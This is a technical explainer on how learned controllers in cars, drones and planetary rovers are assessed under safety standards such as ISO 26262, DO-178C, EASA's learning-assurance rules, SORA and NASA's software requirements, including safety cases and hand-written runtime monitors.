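Developing a complicated component to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which two elements share the requirement. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. Each element must meet the requirement on its own, and the two must be independent enough that no single cause makes both fail and a failure of one does not cause the other to fail.

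A learned planner and a learned monitor would be hard to qualify for B plus B, because ASIL B still calls for evidence that networks lack, such as tracing requirements to units of software. The two networks would also need separate sensors, training data and backbones. In the earlier calculation, the monitor missed one planner mistake in a thousand. The rate of undetected mistakes would double if shared causes accounted for just 0.1% of the planner's mistakes, and hardly any pair of networks trained on similar street scenes could stay below that level.

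D plus QM is more promising. The planner is rated QM, and a short hand-written monitor must meet the whole ASIL D requirement. This works for a limit on speed or lateral acceleration, because the monitor needs only the proposed path and some well-understood sensors. For pedestrians, the monitor also needs their positions. If a learned perception network supplies those, the network must meet the ASIL D requirement, so the decomposition still leaves that requirement on a learned component.

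Even a valid ASIL decomposition covers only faults. A camera network can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing without any fault, and that problem falls under ISO 21448, which doesn't use ASILs. A supplier's "ASIL D" rating for a monitor therefore doesn't measure how many pedestrians it detects.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. The University of York's *SACE*, a method for autonomous systems, analyses hazardous failures one tier of the design at a time, which suits a controller with levels. A branch for the turning car might look like this, with illustrative figures:

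- **Top claim:** the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain.
  - **Turning claim:** it hits a pedestrian on a crossing at most once in 100 million turns.
    - **Planner:** it proposes a path into an occupied crossing at most once in 100,000 turns. *Evidence:* 300,000 representative simulated turns without such a path, and track tests that check the simulator.
    - **Monitor:** it lets through at most one in 1,000 of those paths. *Evidence:* a proof that the code rejects any path too close to a reported pedestrian, and 3,000 scripted dangerous paths, all rejected.
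    - **Interface:** every path goes through the monitor, in metres and seconds, in time for the car to stop. *Evidence:* timing tests under full load, and tests in which engineers replace the path and confirm that the car's motion changes.
    - **Independence:** whatever misleads the planner doesn't also mislead the monitor. *Evidence:* separate sensors, and tests that disturb every shared input.

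The arithmetic is correct, since one in 100,000 times one in 1,000 is one in 100 million. Each test result holds with 95% confidence, but the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%, so an assessor might ask for more runs.

The weak point is the claim that the planner and monitor fail independently, because the planner's real mistakes may happen just when the monitor can't detect the pedestrian. Testing the monitor on 3,000 real mistakes, at one per 100,000 turns, would take 300 million turns. The same number of turns without a collision would support the turning claim directly, without separate claims about the planner, monitor and interface. Dividing the controller cuts the testing to about 300,000 turns, but the whole reduction depends on the independence claim, which has the least direct evidence.

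If developers retrain the planner, the proof for the monitor remains valid, but they have to renew the evidence for the planner and for the independence of the two components, and check the interface between them.

### Waymo's own criteria

Waymo's version of this process uses twelve readiness criteria. They are meant to show that the software meets its stated requirements, drives well in the places where it will operate, and reduces known risks, and that Waymo has ways to catch new ones. The criteria support a broader safety case. A steering committee and a Safety Board check that the remaining risk stays within targets Waymo sets in advance. The company then compares its predictions with crash data from the road.

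Waymo's process resembles the UN approach in having a management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. The main difference is that an approval authority can reject the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while Waymo's own committees accept the risk and regulators learn about a wrong decision afterwards. Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how to make the case for readiness, which is a fair reason to publish its criteria.

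### Cases written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

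The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in February 2026, would override state bans on driverless cars if the manufacturer had developed a safety case, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. At a hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit their safety cases to the government, Smart Cities Dive reports. If both descriptions hold for the final text, a state could be unable to ban a driverless car whose safety case no regulator has read.

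One remedy is independent assessment. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA proposed in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) that manufacturers submit safety-case reports for the regulator to review. Under the UN rules, assessors can also choose their own confirmatory tests, including some at or beyond the edge of the operating domain. Independent assessment helps only if the assessor understands learned systems. When Switzerland asked which authorities must meet the competence requirement, the British representative answered that it applies to those that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. A manufacturer might therefore choose the least demanding authority, and the other members would normally accept the result.

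The other remedy is to check the claims against what happens on the road. Suppose the fleet in the example makes 50 million turns and hits three pedestrians on crossings. If the claimed rate were true, the chance of three or more such collisions would be only about 1.4%, so the authority would have good reason to reopen the case. The authority couldn't use this test on a vague claim that the car "handles crossings safely".

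This check works only for events that manufacturers have to report. In an April 2026 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE pointed out that manufacturers must report a fallback that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. This is because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. Stopping on a railway crossing could therefore count as a successful fallback.

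## Approval of drones and clearance of planetary rovers

The UN rules for cars don't specify how much evidence about a network is enough. Aviation authorities are much more specific about evidence, but they wrote their requirements for hand-coded software, and a trained network can't meaningfully meet some of them. Most small drones don't have to meet these requirements because authorities assess the risk of the flight instead of certifying the aircraft. A planetary rover needs no outside permission to drive.

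### What DO-178C asks of software

Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that gives each piece of software a design assurance level based on the worst effect an error could have. The level determines how much evidence the makers must provide.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |
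| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a large loss of safety margin | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | None | No requirement |

Engineers refine the requirements until a programmer can code from them. They trace the requirements to lines of code and derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If some lines never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the lines shouldn't be there.

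Suppose a drone must land if it is airborne and its battery is below 20%. One test with both conditions true runs the landing command, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the drone doesn't land. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two in which a different condition is the only false one. If the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", the level A tests would expose the mistake, but the level C test would pass.

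Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The network's code is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a function such as ReLU. A single input runs every line, and usually takes both branches of the ReLU because some sums are positive and others negative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which the code reads as data. A network with random weights could also reach full coverage, even though it would probably crash the aircraft.

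### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of learned components to provide evidence about the data and the training instead. It calls this learning assurance. The usual development process is drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. In 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V, which makes a W. De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, describe the steps. The first four belong to the first V and the last two to the second:

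1. Write requirements for the learned component, including its operating domain.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Design and train the model.
4. Verify the trained model on data kept out of training.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Verify it again there, because the conversion can change its output.

De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work at Airbus Defence and Space, apply the process to a hypothetical network that finds a fighter jet in the images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. The network has to recognise F-15s and F-16s, in clear and cloudy weather, over sea and desert. From this they derive requirements for the data:

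- Cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons each make up 25% of the images.
- 30% of the images show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both, and 10% no aircraft.
- No image appears in more than one data set.

The illustrative example shows how data can meet every requirement and still leave gaps. The percentages could be right even if all the cloudy-morning images showed only F-15s. Developers would sort the images into lighting conditions by average brightness, which may not distinguish a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon. Brightness probably also depends on whether the tanker is over sand or water. The third requirement allows two nearly identical frames from the same flight to end up one in the training data and the other in the test data. The network would then do well on the test partly by memorizing. Assigning each whole flight to a single set would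 prevent this.

EASA also wants a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may do on new data than on the test. For $n$ independent test images, the simplest bound is

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. If the network makes no mistakes at all on the 10,000 images, the zero-failure formula gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. But at ten images a second, even 0.03% is about 11 errors an hour. Both bounds also require the test images to come from the same distribution as the images in flight, and successive video frames are far from independent.

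The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the operating domain. Because nobody can trace an output to a rule, the developer shows that the component was tested for the conditions it operates in and monitors whether it has left them. Limits on the roll angle between the two aircraft are easy to monitor, but limits on the type of cloud in the background are hard to monitor. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for defining this domain but that no regulatory guidelines cover the methods for meeting them.

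For now, EASA will accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers trained them offline on a fixed set of labelled examples (supervised learning).

### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules set general specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September.

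A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will adapt the general rules to each part of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on drone design and operation. But the proposal's stated purpose is to extend the rules to more kinds of aviation rather than additional learning methods, so it may not cover reinforcement learning either.

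The first proposal also excludes many self-flying drones for another reason. EASA (2026) sorts AI by the human's role, from level 0, where AI only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or works with them under their oversight. A delivery drone that chooses its own path without human oversight would be at level 3.

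In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), that addresses reinforcement learning and level 3. Concept papers show applicants what EASA is likely to expect, but they aren't binding. Comments closed on 12 August. An unofficial summary of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes an independent oversight system that would replace the human monitor at level 3. This sounds like runtime assurance, and it would have the same problem with shared causes of failure.

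The industry standard, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together, has a similar gap. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue to supervised models that don't change in service, at level C or below. A second issue would cover other methods, such as reinforcement learning. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft.

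| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed | Left for later |
| EASA's second proposal | No sign of publication by September | Not part of its stated purpose |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed | Included, but not binding |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Excluded |
| EUROCAE's gap analysis | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | Its subject |

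The gap analysis will identify what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Requirements that a developer could follow will presumably take longer.

### What this leaves uncovered

RAPTOR, the small policy that turns setpoints into motor commands, shows why these documents don't cover learned flight well. Nobody can label the right motor command for every state of a tumbling quadrotor the way a person can label the position of a jet in an image. Reinforcement learning uses a simulator and a reward instead of labels. Data requirements would therefore have to specify the simulated masses, winds and motor faults, and how often training visited each combination. The policy's actions also determine which states it visits, so retraining it can make the old figures obsolete.

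RAPTOR's final network learned by imitating teachers that had learned by reinforcement. Developers might try to present this as supervised learning, but an assessor would still have to ask whether the teachers' commands were right. It's also unclear whether RAPTOR counts as a model that doesn't change in service, because its weights are fixed but its memory adapts to each aircraft within milliseconds.

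Even with these questions settled, a policy that controls the motors of a large drone over a town might need level A or B. Dividing the controller could lower the level the policy needs. ARP4754, aviation's standard for whole systems, lets independent components share responsibility for preventing a catastrophic failure, for instance with one at level A and the other at level C. A learned policy at level C could then fly under a hand-written monitor at level A, as in the runtime assurance that F3269 describes.

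It is not settled whether EASA would accept this for a flight policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system. The argument would need evidence that the monitor and its fallback can keep the aircraft safe without the policy. A multirotor's fallback has to include a second controller that can stabilise the aircraft.

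### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI proposes beginning with low-risk functions and using existing processes wherever they work. It also limits the first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, and excludes "learning" AI, which continues to change.

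When existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, which had built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper, which sets out how this evidence can meet the airworthiness requirements.

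This is a narrow precedent. The function is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. Engineers could presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any test input, but no such reference exists for a learned flight policy.

The FAA's approach lets it approve a system before a general standard exists, and both the agency and the applicant learn which evidence is useful. But the next applicant can't be sure the same evidence will be enough, especially for a riskier function. EASA's approach should be more predictable once the rules are final, but until then EASA also has to handle applications individually. Neither agency has an established route for approving a reinforcement-learned policy that controls a passenger aircraft.

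### SORA: permission based on the risk of a flight

In Europe, the riskiest drone operations need a certified aircraft, and the least risky need no advance permission. For those in between, the operator usually applies for an authorisation using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

SORA combines ground risk and air risk into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which determines how much evidence the operator needs. Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Air risk depends on how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft.

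One example is a drone two metres across that inspects power lines, first over farmland and then over a town. It flies at 20 m/s, below 120 metres and beyond its operator's sight. The figures follow version 2.5 of SORA.

| Step | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 30 | 3,000 |
| Initial ground risk | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk with a well-tested parachute | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk, from a (lowest) to d | b | c |
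| SAIL | II | IV |
| Target for loss of control | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |

The same drone and software must therefore lose control a hundred times less often over the town than over the farmland. If the evidence came only from flights without a loss of control, the operator would need about 300 flight hours for the farmland and 30,000 for the town. Such evidence suits a learned policy well, because nobody has to interpret the policy's weights. But retraining the policy changes the system, and the operator then has to justify reusing the hours flown before the change.

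SORA sets few requirements for autonomy software at the lower levels and doesn't treat learned software separately. Authorities examine in detail how the software was developed mainly at SAIL V and VI and, in Europe, at SAIL IV. At SAIL V and VI, software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure must follow a development standard that the authority accepts. In Europe, drones at these two levels also need a type certificate, while at SAIL IV EASA verifies the design without issuing one.

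Software must also follow an accepted standard if its errors could let the drone escape into a much riskier area, such as a crowded stadium next to the farmland. An engineer can add a separate geofence, written in ordinary code, that cuts the motors and opens the parachute, so that containment does not depend on the network. This is one of the clearest benefits of a modular design for small drones. However, the geofence does not protect a farmer who is inside the permitted area when the drone falls.

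### The American rule for longer flights

The United States does not yet have a general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, so operators rely on individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed such a rule, Part 108. It would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly up to 400 feet above the ground, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Operators would need approval for the area they fly in. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) adds that certificated operators could use larger aircraft and fleets and fly over people more freely, but would need further safety procedures and staff training.

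The final rule isn't out yet. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held it since 10 July, and that the legal deadline is 7 December 2026. One dispute is over a proposed requirement that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to these drones in some circumstances. The FAA reopened comments on this in January, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

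Right-of-way rules change the situations a learned avoidance policy has to handle. If crewed aircraft without a transmitter must give way to drones, developers might train the policy mainly on aircraft that report their position. But a pilot can't give way to a small drone they can't see, so a safety assessor would still want to know what the policy does when it meets an aircraft that isn't transmitting its position.

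The proposal would replace conventional certification with a manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets standards the FAA accepts. The rules are "performance-based", according to the abstract in the Federal Register, meaning they specify results rather than a design. The evidence a manufacturer must provide about a learned policy would then depend largely on which standards the FAA accepts. If these only required flight tests, a manufacturer might never have to explain how it trained the policy. A standard for runtime assurance would also require evidence about the monitor and the fallback.

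### Who clears a rover to drive

The space agency decides whether a planetary rover's driving software is good enough and accepts the risk of losing the rover. No licensing authority examines the controller, though outside bodies may review other parts of the mission, such as the launch or a nuclear power source.

Two documents set most of NASA's software requirements. NPR 7150.2, the agency's software engineering rules, puts software for crewed spacecraft in class A and normally puts software for uncrewed ones, including rovers, in class B. The companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, requires assurance staff to check the developers' hazard analyses, requirements and tests. For its most important missions, NASA also has a separate organisation verify and validate the software.

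The engineering rules require safety-critical code to reach the same structural coverage as level A aviation software. A network could meet this requirement with very few tests, so meeting it would provide no more assurance on a rover than in an airliner. MLNav largely avoids the problem because the clearance check that must approve each path is conventional code, for which coverage is informative. Engineers can therefore focus the strictest tests on that check.

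European missions use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). In November 2024, ECSS published a handbook on machine learning for space systems, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. Like other ECSS handbooks, it offers guidance rather than requirements. One design it describes is a "safety cage", which surrounds a learned component with checks that keep its behaviour within safe limits. On a rover, a cage might reject camera images that are too dark, reject any path steeper than 15 degrees, and stop the rover if the network doesn't produce an output in time. The clearance check around MLNav's network works on the same principle, and neither detects hazards that nobody has written into it, such as soft sand.

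Leaving the decision to the agency creates a conflict of interest, because the organisation that accepts the risk also wants the mission to succeed. NASA tries to limit this by giving engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from that of the project's managers. It strengthened this separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 and investigators found that schedule pressure had influenced safety decisions. The officials can object to a risk and take the disagreement to higher management, but they still work for NASA.

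### Losing a mission and losing a life

An agency can reasonably accept a risk to a rover that no authority would allow for people. Suppose a cautious planner drives 100 metres a day and never loses the rover. A learned planner drives 150 metres a day, but each drive has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the mission. Over 300 planned drives, the cautious planner covers 30 kilometres. With the learned planner, the chance of losing the rover is

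$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

but the expected distance is still about 39 kilometres. Mission managers might choose the learned planner if distance matters most, or the cautious one if the best site is at the end of the route. They might also use the cautious planner until the rover has finished its main task. The same reasoning would be unacceptable with astronauts on board, because extra distance can't compensate for a 26% chance of killing them.

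This is also why the review of a rover's plan can be flexible. For the drives that Claude planned, NASA could decide for itself which checks were enough, and the worst likely result was a damaged or stuck rover. A company that wanted a language model to plan routes for a passenger vehicle couldn't decide that for everyone on the road.

In 2024, NASA chose three companies to design a lunar rover that astronauts could drive and that could also operate without them. Because the rover would carry people, any software that could endanger them would come under NASA's human-rating requirements, which aim to prevent any single failure from killing or permanently disabling an astronaut. The requirements also call for the crew to be able to override automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The crew would therefore need an interface that shows a learned planner's next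 action early enough for them to intervene.

Stopping may no longer be safe either. If astronauts have two hours of oxygen in reserve and can walk at 3 km/h, a rover that breaks down more than 6 kilometres from base could strand them. The monitor therefore has to limit how far the rover drives from shelter, just as a drone's monitor has to reserve enough battery to reach a landing site. A planner that always falls back on halting and waiting for Earth would have to change.

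Near astronauts, a lunar rover would need to detect people in spacesuits and predict where they will walk, as well as check the ground. It would also need more room to stop. The Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's, so with the same grip a vehicle can brake only a sixth as hard. A vehicle that could brake at 4.9 m/s² on Earth would need about 1.8 metres to stop from 15 km/h there and about 11 metres on the Moon, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. Developers would have very few real images for training or testing, so they would have to rely mostly on simulation and on people in suits on Earth, who don't move as they would on the Moon.
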